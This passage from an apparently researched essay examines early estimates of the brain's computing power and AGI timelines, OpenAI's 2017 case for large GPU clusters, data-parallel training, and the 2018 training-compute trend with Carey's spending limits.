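Dettmers compared the brain with supercomputers using their scores on HPCG, a newer test than LINPACK, which the TOP500 list uses for its rankings. LINPACK multiplies large dense matrices and makes few demands on memory or the network. HPCG needs much more communication and is closer to the programs that scientists run. China's Tianhe-2, the fastest machine at the time, reached 0.58 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on HPCG. The brain estimate is 1.9 million times higher, or 21 doublings away.

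| Doubling time | Dettmers's date | Date recalculated from mid-2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's law (18 months in his chart) | 2037 | 2047 |
| 1.8 years, the average of the previous 60 years | 2053 | 2053 |
| 3 years, to allow for bottlenecks | 2078 | 2078 |

The 2037 date seems to be a mistake, since it would require a doubling about every year. Dettmers gave the most weight to 2078 because he expected the main limit to become network bandwidth, which doubled about every three years. McCalpin's rates imply doubling times of 3.3 years for memory bandwidth and 3.8 years for interconnect bandwidth, so three years was not a pessimistic assumption for those components.

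Dettmers thought that even HPCG overstated how fast supercomputers would run deep learning. When several machines train one network, each calculates changes to the weights from its own share of the data, then they all exchange the results. He wrote that deep learning would run more slowly on some TOP500 machines than on a desktop computer because they would spend so long on these exchanges. The newest network equipment carried 100 gigabits (12.5 GB) per second. At that rate, sending the changes for a billion four-byte weights takes about a third of a second, and faster GPUs don't shorten that time.

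But HPCG was a poor stand-in for neural networks, which mostly do dense matrix multiplication, the operation LINPACK measures. A well-designed training program can therefore get much closer to peak speed than a typical scientific program. Epoch AI reports 30–50% utilisation for large distributed training runs, which shows that engineers later kept communication overhead under control. Dettmers had identified a real bottleneck, but he underestimated how well people could design networks and clusters around it.

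### How much computation a neuron needs

The two men's hardware assumptions hardly affect the outcome. Cannell's estimate for the brain, 10¹⁵ operations per second, is less than twice the practical speed of Tianhe-2, so a supercomputer would have reached it by about 2018 even at Dettmers's slowest rate of growth. Reaching Dettmers's estimate of 10²¹ would have taken a billion GPUs under Cannell's hardware assumptions, at a cost of $1 trillion.

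Five years later, Joseph Carlsmith examined the brain figure at much greater length in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any mental task the brain can. Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts, but warned that they were not a representative sample and may have leaned towards lower numbers.

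Carlsmith most trusted the method that starts from signals between neurons. In Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, his summary of the study, he estimates that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and assumes that each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so about 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, that comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹.

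Cannell's formula is a version of this calculation with one operation per signal. His 10 trillion synapses are a tenth of Carlsmith's lowest count, and his 100 Hz is at least a hundred times too fast for an average neuron, so his 10¹⁵ falls within Carlsmith's range partly because the two errors offset each other. The high rate is still a fair assumption for an ordinary artificial network, which has to update every synapse at every step, whether or not a biological neuron would have fired.

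Dettmers's total equals about 12 billion FLOP/s for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Carlsmith allows between 100 and a million. The top of his range covers the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which describes the electrical currents in a neuron with differential equations and takes about 1.2 million FLOP/s. He expected many computational neuroscientists to consider even that model more detailed than necessary. Some of the simpler models in his range also include computation in dendrites, so accounting for the 2013 discoveries doesn't by itself lead to an estimate of 10²¹ FLOP/s.

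Another problem for Dettmers is that he attributed almost all of the brain's computation to the cerebellum. It has about 80% of the brain's neurons by Carlsmith's figures, but uses less than 10% of the energy. Energy is an imperfect guide to computation, but it would be strange if nearly all of the brain's computation used less than a tenth of its energy.

Other methods gave Carlsmith a wider spread:

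| Method | Estimate for the whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Signals between neurons | 10¹³–10¹⁷ |
| Moravec's figure for the retina, scaled up | 10¹²–10¹⁵ |
| Neural networks that imitate the retina, scaled up | 10¹⁶–10²⁰ |
| Communication between neurons, compared with supercomputers | 10¹⁶–3 × 10¹⁷ |

AI Impacts based its estimate on communication, which Dettmers thought FLOP/s did not measure. It treated each signal across a synapse as one step through a network and compared the brain with supercomputers on a test that measures such steps. Its estimate is still more than 3,000 times lower than his.

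Carlsmith did find some support for a figure as high as Dettmers's. In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues published a deep neural network that models a single neuron, and scaling its computation up to the whole brain could imply about 10²¹ FLOP/s. This estimate resembles Dettmers's argument that each neuron is a convolutional network, and it has the same weakness, because an artificial network that imitates a neuron may use far more arithmetic than the neuron's task requires.

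Another rough check is the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. Given that minimum, an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform about 10²¹ 8-bit operations a second, or about 10¹⁹ with the multiplier circuits used today. Dettmers's figure would put the brain at or beyond those limits if the brain worked like a digital computer. This doesn't disprove the figure, because the brain may work differently, but several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were confident that it needs far less computation.

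Putting Carlsmith's figures into Dettmers's projection shows how little the growth rate matters beside the brain estimate:

| Brain estimate, FLOP/s | Doubling every 18 months | Every 1.8 years | Every 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 2017 | 2017 | 2018 |
| 10¹⁷ | 2027 | 2029 | 2038 |
| 1.075 × 10²¹ | 2047 | 2053 | 2078 |

Halving the growth rate delays the dates in the top row by about a year, while moving from the top row to the bottom row adds at least 30 years.

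### Whether software has to copy the brain

Dettmers anticipated the reply that good software might need less computation than the brain, and called it arrogant. Nobody knew how the brain learns, so he saw no basis for claiming to do better. He also argued that evolution had already made the brain efficient. A large brain needs so much food that an animal can barely support it, and the pressure to evolve efficiency is strongest on the organs that use the most energy.

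The food argument shows at most that the brain is efficient with its own materials. Chemical reactions happen in a neuron whether or not they count as computation, and simulating them on a digital chip can take a lot of computing power. A machine that gets the same result in another way doesn't have to simulate them. Evolution also worked within limits that engineers don't share, and Carlsmith lists the volume of the skull, the size of the genome and evolution's inability to start again with a new design. He found such reasons to expect a lower figure more convincing than the reasons to expect a higher one. He compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count can show that 100,000 bricks are enough to cross the river, but another bridge might need fewer.

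Dettmers considered a similar comparison, which he associated with the deep learning researcher Yann LeCun. Bird flight is extremely complicated, but a simple account of air flowing around a wing is enough to build an aeroplane. Dettmers conceded that there was some truth in this and asked which details were essential. That was a fair question in 2015, and Carlsmith's experts still disagreed about it in 2020. But Dettmers's estimate assumes that the details in his own model of the neuron are the essential ones, and he gave no evidence that a simpler model would fail.

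Image recognition offers a partial test, because computers can already do some of what the visual system does. EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10⁹ FLOP to classify a picture, so matching the ten pictures a second that people can recognise takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Dettmers had warned against such comparisons, because people can judge an unfamiliar plant's age and need for water without knowing its name, but a classifier supplies only the name. Carlsmith tried to allow for such gaps. In his most demanding case, he assumed that full human ability would take 1,000 times as much computation and that the task uses only 1% of the primary visual cortex, which gives 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain. He described these inputs as "very made-up", but they would have to be wrong by another factor of several thousand to reach 10²¹.

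None of these figures includes the computation needed for training. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. Cannell at least tried to estimate the computation needed to find a working design, with his million simulated lifetimes. Dettmers left learning out because he didn't think anyone understood it well enough to estimate. So a supercomputer that matched the brain's speed on the date he projected could still have been far too slow to produce a mind.

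### Whether the hardware would keep improving

Cannell wrote that Moore's law for GPUs "still has some steam left" and that software was improving faster than hardware. Nvidia promised a tenfold gain in deep learning from its next generation of GPUs, but he accepted about fourfold, with a factor of two from the new design and manufacturing process and another factor of two from 16-bit arithmetic.

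Dettmers expected physical and economic limits to slow progress in computing. He predicted that electrons would begin to leak between circuits through quantum tunnelling in 2016 or 2017, and that transistors would be only a few atoms across by about 2025. A chip factory already cost $9 billion, and the price was rising by 7–10% a year. The supercomputer Tianhe-2 drew 24 megawatts, which cost about $23 million a year. He expected stacked memory to improve bandwidth once more but saw nothing to follow it. He was just as pessimistic in November 2017, when he told a commenter that AGI was at least a century away at the current rate of progress.

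The chips improved faster than he feared. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's fastest datacenter GPUs doubled every 1.3 years, which is faster than any rate he named, although this was peak speed, which he distrusted. By 2020, a V100 costing about $10,000 could perform up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, according to Open Philanthropy, so ten of them had the arithmetic speed that Carlsmith thought was probably enough.

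His concern about memory has held up better. Carlsmith assumed that a machine would have enough memory and bandwidth to keep its arithmetic units busy, and warned that one could not tell from his figures which actual computers would match a brain. A single H100 reaches about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16 bits, but at one byte per synapse, storing the 100 trillion synapses in Cannell's article would take 100,000 GB, the memory of 1,250 H100s.

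## OpenAI's case for very large clusters, 2016 to 2017

In 2015, Cannell doubted that anyone could make 100,000 GPUs work together, and Dettmers thought large machines would lose much of their speed to exchanging data. By mid-2017, the founders of OpenAI believed that engineers were solving this problem and that a laboratory needed a very large cluster to stay competitive. OpenAI was then a nonprofit research laboratory with 55 employees. Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others had announced it in December 2015.

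The founders' emails are public because Musk later sued. In *Elon Musk Wanted an OpenAI For-Profit*, OpenAI (2024) published some of them to show that he had backed the kind of plan he was now attacking. The company chose which emails to include and blacked out some passages, but they are still better evidence than later memories because Sutskever and Brockman wrote them before they could know how the hardware would develop.

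### From ideas to hardware

In February 2016, Musk wrote that he was surprised the field was taking so long to "figure out concepts", and that linking many deep networks sounded like the right approach. Sutskever, who had worked on machine translation at Google, disagreed, saying that nobody could build AI yet because researchers lacked key ideas. He added that computers might also be too slow, but nobody could tell. He thought massive clusters were well worth having, but less important than the top people who produced the ideas. He named three unsolved problems: learning without labelled examples, applying what a system has learned to a new task, and learning over a lifetime.

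In a March 2024 post, OpenAI (2024) says its founders originally planned to raise $100 million. In early 2017, they began to calculate how much computation AGI might take and concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year. In a later post, OpenAI attributes part of this change to a project on the video game Dota 2, which needed far more computation than they had expected.

Sutskever explained his reasoning in an update to Musk and Brockman on 12 June 2017. A laboratory can use a cluster to run many experiments at once or to finish one big experiment quickly. He thought that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. In the past, Google's thousands of GPUs let it run more experiments than a university but could not make any single one much faster, so academic laboratories could compete. Now researchers could combine hundreds of GPUs and hundreds of CPUs to run an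 experiment 100 times bigger in about the same time. The smallest cluster that could keep a laboratory competitive had therefore grown 10- to 100-fold.

Sutskever gave no source for the 95%, and his argument depends on it. If running many experiments at once matters more than he thought, Google had a large advantage all along, and the new methods changed less. One of his own examples supports this possibility. In July he mentioned that Google had used about 100 times the usual amount of computation to choose the design of an image classifier. An automated search like that tries many designs, and a month earlier he had called that use of a cluster much less valuable.

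### How hundreds of GPUs train one network

Sutskever's argument relied on progress in data-parallel training. In this method, every GPU holds a complete copy of the network. At each step, the software divides a batch of examples among the GPUs, and each GPU runs the forward and backward passes on its share. The backward pass calculates the gradient, which has one number for each weight. The GPUs then add their gradients together, an operation called allreduce, and all make the same change to their weights. The copies stay identical, so the cluster behaves much like one very large GPU.

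This only saves time if the GPUs can exchange gradients about as fast as they compute them. The batch also has to grow with the cluster. If 256 GPUs share a batch of 256 images, each GPU gets one image and does very little arithmetic before it has to communicate again. But larger batches mean fewer weight updates, and earlier researchers had often found that this made the trained network less accurate.

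At Facebook, Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, dealt with both problems on a standard test. They trained ResNet-50, a network with about 25 million weights, on the 1.28 million labelled photographs of ImageNet. At four bytes per weight, the gradient is 100 megabytes (MB). With an efficient allreduce, each server sends and receives this many bytes per step:

2 × (p − 1) / p × b

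Here p is the number of servers and b is the size of the gradient. For Facebook's 32 servers, with eight GPUs each, that comes to 194 MB. For 1,000 servers it would be just under 200 MB, so the traffic per server barely grows as the cluster gets larger. (The number of rounds of messages does grow. One common method takes 62 rounds for 32 servers, while the one Facebook preferred takes 10 and ran three times as fast.)

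The backward pass took about 0.12 seconds on a P100, Nvidia's datacenter GPU of 2016. Moving 200 MB in that time requires about 13 gigabits per second, or 15 with overheads, and the servers had 50-gigabit network cards. The software also sent each layer's gradient as soon as it was ready, while the GPU computed the next one, so most of the communication added no extra time.

The larger batch was harder to train with because each update had to move the weights about 32 times as far. At 32 images per GPU, the cluster processed 8,192 images per step, compared with 256 on a single server. Both the cluster and the server went through the training images 90 times, so the cluster made about 14,000 updates instead of 450,000.

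A short derivation shows why this can work. Let w be the weights and η the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. After k small batches with average gradients g₁ to gₖ, the weights are

w − η(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₖ)

One update on all k batches together uses the average of the gradients, so it gives

w − η′(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₖ) / k

The results match if η′ = kη, provided the gradients would have been nearly the same at every step. Goyal and colleagues therefore raised the learning rate from 0.1 to 3.2. The assumption fails early in training, when the gradients change quickly, so they increased the rate gradually over the first five passes through the data.

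| Training method | GPUs | Images per batch | Error on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single server | 8 | 256 | 23.60% |
| Full learning rate from the start | 256 | 8,192 | 24.84% |
| Low rate for five passes, then full rate | 256 | 8,192 | 25.88% |
| Gradual increase over five passes | 256 | 8,192 | 23.74% |

The 0.14-percentage-point gap between the best cluster result and the single server's result is about as large as the random variation between runs. Training time fell from 29 hours to one, so 32 times the hardware gave 29 times the speed, an efficiency of about 90%.

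Sutskever cited this result in July 2017 and attributed it to a specially configured cluster with high-bandwidth interconnects. Facebook used Nvidia's fast NVLink connections inside each server but standard Ethernet between servers, and Goyal and colleagues described the equipment as commodity hardware. This helps his case, because any laboratory with enough money could do the same. He was less accurate when he wrote that until very recently there had been "no way" to use many GPUs together for faster experiments. Goyal and colleagues mention an earlier researcher who had trained on ImageNet with batches of up to 5,120 images without losing accuracy. They contributed a simple rule that worked across a wide range of batch sizes without a new search for the right settings.

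With their method, the error began to rise above 8,192 images per batch, and training failed above 65,536. At 32 images per GPU, this job could therefore use only about 256 GPUs. ResNet-50 was also easy to distribute because it is small. For a network with a billion weights, the exchange would take about 1.3 seconds per step on the same network cards, which would slow training unless the GPUs had at least that much computing to do in the meantime.

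### Dota 2 as evidence

OpenAI's own evidence came from Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. The company's software learned by playing against itself. In June 2017, Sutskever reported that every experiment used more than 1,000 processor cores, though the team was still working on a one-against-one version with very small networks. Adding hardware made the software play better. He expected the full game to need experiments at least ten times larger, and asked for ten times as many GPUs within one or two months. On 11 August, according to OpenAI, the software beat the world's best players at one-against-one.

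The full game took until April 2019, when OpenAI Five beat the world champions. As Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe it, the system averaged gradients over as many as 1,536 GPUs, with nearly three million moments of play in each batch. Training took about 6.7 × 10²² FLOP. The team used an existing learning method and got most of its improvement from scale, which is good evidence for Sutskever's view, at least in a game that a computer can play against itself without limit. (The match used 17 of the game's 117 characters and left out a few items.)

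But OpenAI used its extra hardware less efficiently than Facebook did. In one experiment, Berner and colleagues made the batch eight times larger, which takes eight times as many machines. The system reached a given level of skill only about 2.5 times as fast, so it used about three times as much computation. They had not adjusted the learning rate for each batch size, and they thought the gain would be larger later in training. Even so, the speedup was well short of Sutskever's claim in June that a big cluster could run a large experiment 100 times faster.

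They also found that the quality of the training data mattered even more than the amount of computation. Using each piece of game data two or three times instead of once, or using data a few minutes old, could halve the speed of learning. A laboratory with more GPUs but slower connections between its game simulators and training machines could have wasted much of its advantage.

### The July memo

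On 12 July 2017, Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman a longer memo under the subject line "The business of building AGI". Its argument runs as follows:

1. Neural networks were the right approach from the beginning, and researchers needed modern hardware to make them work.
2. AI breakthroughs have consistently come from models that take 7–10 days to train.
3. The speed of hardware therefore limits which breakthroughs are possible.
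4. Deep learning hardware will become ten times faster each year for the next four to five years.
5. Once researchers can run the relevant experiments in 7–10 days, they will find the right algorithms.
6. An organisation with enough hardware can therefore build AGI, and the hardware will cost less than $10 billion.

The growth forecast was extraordinary. Tenfold a year is 10,000-fold in four years, while the highest rate McCalpin gave for processors, 60% a year, is less than sevenfold. Sutskever said that the gain would come from new chips designed for highly parallel work, and that it did not depend on smaller transistors or faster clocks. He didn't specify whether he meant the speed of a chip, the speed of a cluster or the computation that a dollar buys. (At the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues later measured, Nvidia's fastest datacenter chips gained about eightfold in four years.)

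Sutskever gave no calculation for the $10 billion either, but his other figures show how much that figure depends on the growth forecast. He expected 4,400 more GPUs to cost at most $12 million, or about $2,700 each. At that price, $10 billion buys 3.7 million GPUs. If each is 10,000 times as fast as a 2017 GPU, the cluster equals 37 billion 2017 GPUs, enough even for Dettmers's estimate of the brain. At McCalpin's growth rate of 60% a year, it equals about 24 million, which is still far more than Cannell thought necessary but only a few per cent of what Dettmers's estimate requires. Accepting the $10 billion figure therefore meant accepting either very fast hardware growth or a fairly low estimate of what AGI needs.

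The memo also contained several forecasts with dates:

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| End of August 2017 | OpenAI will completely solve the problem of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network fail |
| By July 2020 | Robotics is "completely solved" |
| By July 2020 | AI solves a long-standing unproven theorem |
| By July 2020 | AI systems consistently win programming competitions |
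| By July 2020 | Chatbots are convincing, but none passes the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person |
| As early as July 2021 | An overnight experiment uses enough computation to have a real chance of producing AGI, given the right algorithm |
| Two to four years later | Researchers find that algorithm by experimenting with competing AI agents in a simulation |

Together, the last two rows imply that AGI would arrive between 2023 and 2025. If computing power grew tenfold a year, a ten-hour overnight run in 2021 would do as much computing as the same number of 2017 machines would in 11 years.

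### The 7–10 day rule

Sutskever explained why the rule might hold. If an experiment takes longer than 7–10 days, researchers struggle to keep all the details in their heads and improve on it. If it takes less time, they use a bigger model. He called this a statement about human psychology more than about AI. He did not list any breakthroughs with their training times.

That explanation suggests a selection effect. If researchers choose models that take about a week to train, most serious projects will take about a week, including the ones that fail. A list of breakthroughs would show the same 7–10 days even if faster hardware had contributed nothing to them. Testing whether hardware mattered would require the training times of failed projects, or ideas that failed on slow hardware and then worked on fast hardware. Neural networks are the best example of such an idea, and Sutskever began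 his memo with them. But researchers had also gained much larger sets of training data in the meantime, so faster hardware was not the only reason neural networks began to work.

The claim that hardware limits discovery mostly holds despite this objection. If nobody will wait more than ten days, the speed of the hardware determines the largest model anyone will try. The ten-day limit is the weak point, because OpenAI soon went far beyond it.

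Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI Five trained for 180 days, spread over ten months, 25 times as long as AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's sister company DeepMind. AlphaGo therefore took about seven days, as the rule predicts, but OpenAI Five took far longer. To avoid waiting for the run to end, the team altered the network about every two weeks during training, a procedure they called "surgery", and tested changes in smaller runs of about a week. People wanted quick feedback, as Sutskever had thought, but they could get it without finishing the main run. A laboratory that trains for 180 days instead of ten gets 18 times as much computation from the same cluster, so it can partly make up for having less hardware by training longer.

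Sutskever acknowledged that researchers did not yet know how to make a system use its understanding of one thing to learn another, be curious, look for underlying causes as a scientist does, or adapt to unfamiliar situations. He had also listed the first of these problems in February 2016. He expected researchers with enough hardware to solve all of them, and compared AI to physics, where people would "quickly figure out how the universe works" if they had a big enough particle accelerator.

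This is the least convincing part of the memo. AGI may be impossible on slow computers, just as some discoveries in physics are impossible without a large enough accelerator. But a large accelerator doesn't guarantee a complete theory of physics. The successes of 2012 to 2017 were mostly on tasks that the existing kinds of network could learn, so they are weak evidence of how quickly researchers would find ideas for the tasks that those networks couldn't learn.

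Sutskever still thought talented people mattered. In the same memo he asked to expand the staff from 55 to 200 by January 2020, and described OpenAI as short of "smart people trying out ideas". But since 2016 he had come to think those people needed more hardware. He was also asking one of OpenAI's main donors for money, which gave him a reason to sound confident.

### GPUs, Cerebras and a company that could raise billions

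Sutskever's immediate request was to expand OpenAI's cluster from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible. The hardware would cost up to $12 million, and running it for a year would cost $5–6 million. He estimated that the research group Google Brain had about 100,000 GPUs and Facebook's AI laboratory had 15,000–20,000, so even after the expansion OpenAI would have had only a twentieth as many as Google Brain. The next day, Brockman told a colleague that Musk had said to "do what we need to do" about the GPUs.

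Buying ordinary GPUs would not put OpenAI ahead of Google, so Sutskever also proposed to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". His best hope was Cerebras, a start-up that designed chips the size of a silicon wafer. Much of the data that a GPU cluster sends over cables can stay on a chip that large. Sutskever thought exclusive access to the design would put OpenAI far ahead, if the chips turned out to be real.

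Brockman and Musk discussed a "reverse merger" with Cerebras on 13 July. According to Data Center Dynamics, Sutskever later listed merger terms and further checks on the company in a meeting agenda, but the deal does not seem to have gone ahead. In September he and Brockman told Musk that they expected any purchase to go through Tesla, Musk's car company, whose duty to its shareholders might conflict with OpenAI's mission. OpenAI and Cerebras eventually worked together, and Altman called Cerebras a "close partner" in October 2026 (International Business Times, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Called Cerebras a 'Close Partner.' Its Stock Surged*, 2026).

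Brockman testified at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit that he had owned shares in Cerebras at times when OpenAI was planning to spend heavily on its chips, according to The Indian Express' *$30B stake, Sam Altman ties*. The emails don't mention the shares, and Brockman said he had told colleagues about the investment but had not told Musk directly. If he already held the shares in 2017, he stood to gain from the merger he was recommending.

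The largest consequence was the plan to turn OpenAI into a business. OpenAI says the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Donations on that scale could pay for 5,000 GPUs, but $10 billion was about 75 times the total raised. On 21 July 2017, Brockman proposed that OpenAI remain a nonprofit until the end of the year, become a for-profit AI research and hardware company in 2018, and later become a government project. After the Dota victory in August, Musk wrote that it was time for the next step and called the win "the triggering event".

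The talks failed over control. Musk wanted to hold a majority of the shares and be chief executive, and Sutskever and Brockman feared that he would end up with sole power over AGI. Brockman testified that they also doubted Musk had the patience to run the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Brockman Says Musk’s Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI* (2026). Musk left the board in February 2018, and OpenAI created a for-profit arm without him in March 2019.

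In court, Brockman said that Musk had pushed for a for-profit company because a charity would struggle to raise enough money, according to Geo News' *Musk wanted $80 billion to colonise Mars, helped turn OpenAI 'for profit'*. Musk, however, testified that he knew about the early talks but that Altman had assured him OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, according to Business Standard's *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*.

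Both sides had a lot to gain from their version of events. Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, and Musk had founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023 (Gulf News, *OpenAI co-founder under fire in Musk trial over $30 billion stake*, 2026). Musk sought $150 billion in damages, to be paid to the nonprofit. The jury rejected his suit in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

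The emails show that they agreed, though, on the cost of competing. In December 2018, ten months after leaving the board, Musk told Sutskever, Brockman and Altman that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately".

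## The training-compute curve of 2018 and the dispute over its meaning

In May 2018, OpenAI published figures that Sutskever's memo had lacked. *AI and Compute* estimated the computation used to train well-known systems from 2012 onwards. The computation in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months, rising 300,000-fold in all. OpenAI measured the computation used to train one model because it expected this to track the power of the best systems more closely than GPU speed or the size of the biggest datacenter would.

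The critics mostly accepted the numbers but argued about how long such growth could last and whether it made AGI look closer or further away.

### How OpenAI made the estimates

The analysis measures compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or about 10²⁰ FLOP, which an H100 running at its 16-bit peak would take about a day to perform. According to the original chart caption, which AI Impacts reproduces, OpenAI tried to count the operations that a run actually performed, and gave each addition or multiplication the same weight at any precision. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic could therefore raise the total without extra hardware.

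When researchers had published enough about a network's design, OpenAI counted its operations directly. The calculation for the image classifier ResNet-152 is:

11.4 billion × 2 × 3 × 1.2 million × 128 = 1.05 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

Each forward pass takes 11.4 billion multiply-adds, at two operations each. Tripling that to include the backward pass and multiplying by 1.2 million images and 128 epochs gives about 0.12 petaflop/s-days.

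For other systems, OpenAI estimated compute from the hardware and the training time, usually assuming 33% utilisation. AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that drew many researchers to deep learning, trained for five to six days on two GPUs with a peak of 1.58 trillion FLOP/s each. This method gives 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, and counting the operations gives 0.0054. The two methods agree less closely for a 2016 project in which Google trained 12,800 small networks to find a good design, where they give 22 and 31 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate within a factor of two or three, which is enough to plot a 300,000-fold rise.

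AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program that learned Go entirely by playing against itself, was at the top of the range. It took about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, 300,000 times AlexNet's total. The line of best fit through the chart doubles every 3.43 months, which OpenAI first rounded to 3.5 and later to 3.4. A doubling every 18 months would have given only a 12-fold rise over the same period.

The headline compares two systems, but its growth rate doesn't depend heavily on the choice of the second. Google's 2016 translation system took 79 petaflop/s-days to train by OpenAI's estimate, 14,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. A rise of that size in four years also means a doubling about every 3.5 months. But the 79 figure is shaky. OpenAI calculated about 2.4 petaflop/s-days for a research version of the system, then multiplied by 32 as a guess at how much more training the commercial version received.

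OpenAI also selected systems that had used a lot of computation for their time, so the curve doesn't show how much an important idea typically needed. An appendix lists several important results that needed very little. One is the transformer, the design behind later language models, which was introduced in a 2017 paper. Training it took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, less than ResNet-152 and about 20,000 times less than AlphaGo Zero.

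### More chips and more money

OpenAI divided the history into four periods:

| Period | Typical hardware for large results | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2012 | GPUs uncommon in machine learning | Results on the chart hard to achieve |
| 2012–2014 | 1–8 GPUs at 1–2 trillion FLOP/s each | 0.001–0.1 |
| 2014–2016 | 10–100 GPUs at 5–10 trillion FLOP/s each | 0.1–10 |
| 2016–2017 | Larger clusters, Google's TPUs, faster connections | Up to almost 2,000 |

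Between 2012–2014 and 2014–2016, the number of GPUs rose about 11-fold and the speed of each about fivefold, using the logarithmic midpoint of each range. After 2016, researchers found more ways to use many chips at once, including very large batches (as at Facebook) and automated design searches (as at Google). OpenAI concluded that the trend came mainly from researchers using and paying for more chips, and less from better chips.

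In her 2020 talk *Reasons you might think human-level AI is unlikely to happen soon*, Asya Bergal, a researcher at AI Impacts, estimated that computation per dollar improved about 1.2-fold a year from 2012 to 2016, and between 1.5- and 3-fold a year after that. Even at the top of her range, computation per dollar rose about 19-fold from 2012 to 2018, so spending on the largest training run had to rise about 16,000-fold for its compute to grow 300,000-fold.

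A laboratory can raise its spending that fast only if it starts from almost nothing. AlexNet was trained on two gaming cards, and OpenAI believed that by 2018 the largest training runs used hardware that cost several million dollars. It still saw room for growth because the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. Companies also did most of their neural-network computing to run finished models, and they could move some of those chips to training. OpenAI thought the trend could last several more years, but claimed only that it would be a mistake to be confident it would stop soon.

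An addendum extended the data back to 1959. From then until 2012, the computation used in notable results doubled about every two years, roughly in line with Moore's law. OpenAI considered these older estimates accurate only to within a factor of ten, but such errors are far too small to explain the change in slope. The change fits the view that researchers spent fairly constant sums for decades and then began to spend much more.

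### Brockman's forecast to Congress

On 26 June 2018, Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, presented the curve at a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives. He expected the trend to continue for five years on "today's proven hardware technologies", with no need for quantum or optical computers. He compared the growth to a phone battery's life increasing from one day to 800 years, and then to 100 million years five years later. The arithmetic is right, since five years of doubling every 3.5 months multiplies the total by about 145,000.

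His written statement, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, is more cautious. In it he also expects the trend to continue, but for the next five years he predicts only "substantial increases in compute each year", which would be true even if growth slowed to a doubling a year. His main evidence is that OpenAI was tracking more than 45 start-ups building AI chips, most of them with technology that needed no further breakthrough.

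From there, Brockman argued that AGI might arrive sooner than people expected. AI needs algorithms, data and computation. Data was becoming less of an obstacle, because networks could learn from ordinary books without human labels, or from simulations, which could produce as much data as computing power allowed. Computation was growing enormously. Nobody knew whether researchers would soon have good enough algorithms, so he concluded that it was impossible to rule out near-term AGI with confidence.

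Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's investigative agency, told the same hearing that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was unlikely for decades, if it ever came. He said the problem was complex and intelligence had no agreed definition. When a congressman asked about the disagreement, Brockman replied that he was not predicting AGI soon, only saying that the next five years were "in a fog".

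This makes Brockman's position hard to refute, but it also means that the position depends little on the curve. If nobody knows whether the algorithms are nearly good enough, nobody could have ruled out near-term AGI even if training compute had grown half as fast. To get a date or a probability from the curve, he would have needed some estimate of how much computation is enough.

### Carey's limit on spending

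Two weeks later, in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018), Ryan Carey of the Future of Humanity Institute asked when the experiments would become too expensive. To answer this, he needed to know how fast the cost was growing, how much the largest experiment already cost, and the most that anyone would pay.

A doubling every 3.5 months is a tenfold rise every 0.97 years. AI Impacts had found that the price of computation falls tenfold every 4 to 12 years, depending on the data. Subtracting one growth rate from the other gives the growth in cost:

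1 / 0.97 − 1 / 12 = 0.95 powers of ten a year

1 / 0.97 − 1 / 4 = 0.78 powers of ten a year

So the cost of the largest experiment rises tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years. Carey gives 1.1 to 1.4 years because the formula in his footnote uses 0.97 instead of 1 / 0.97. The error makes his deadlines three to six months too late but doesn't affect his argument.

He estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million. The final run would have cost $35 million at the public price for Google's chips, but he thought Google's own costs were about a tenth of that, and he added an allowance for earlier experiments. He set the ceiling for companies at $20 billion, roughly the annual research budget of Amazon or Google. For the US government, he set it at 1% of GDP, or $200 billion, because the Manhattan Project had cost a total of nearly 1% of 1945 GDP over three years.

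| Who pays | Ceiling | Years to reach it, by Carey | Corrected | Date, from July 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large technology company | $20 billion | 3.7–4.6 | 3.5–4.2 | 2022 |
| The US government | $200 billion | 4.9–6.0 | 4.5–5.5 | Early 2023 to early 2024 |

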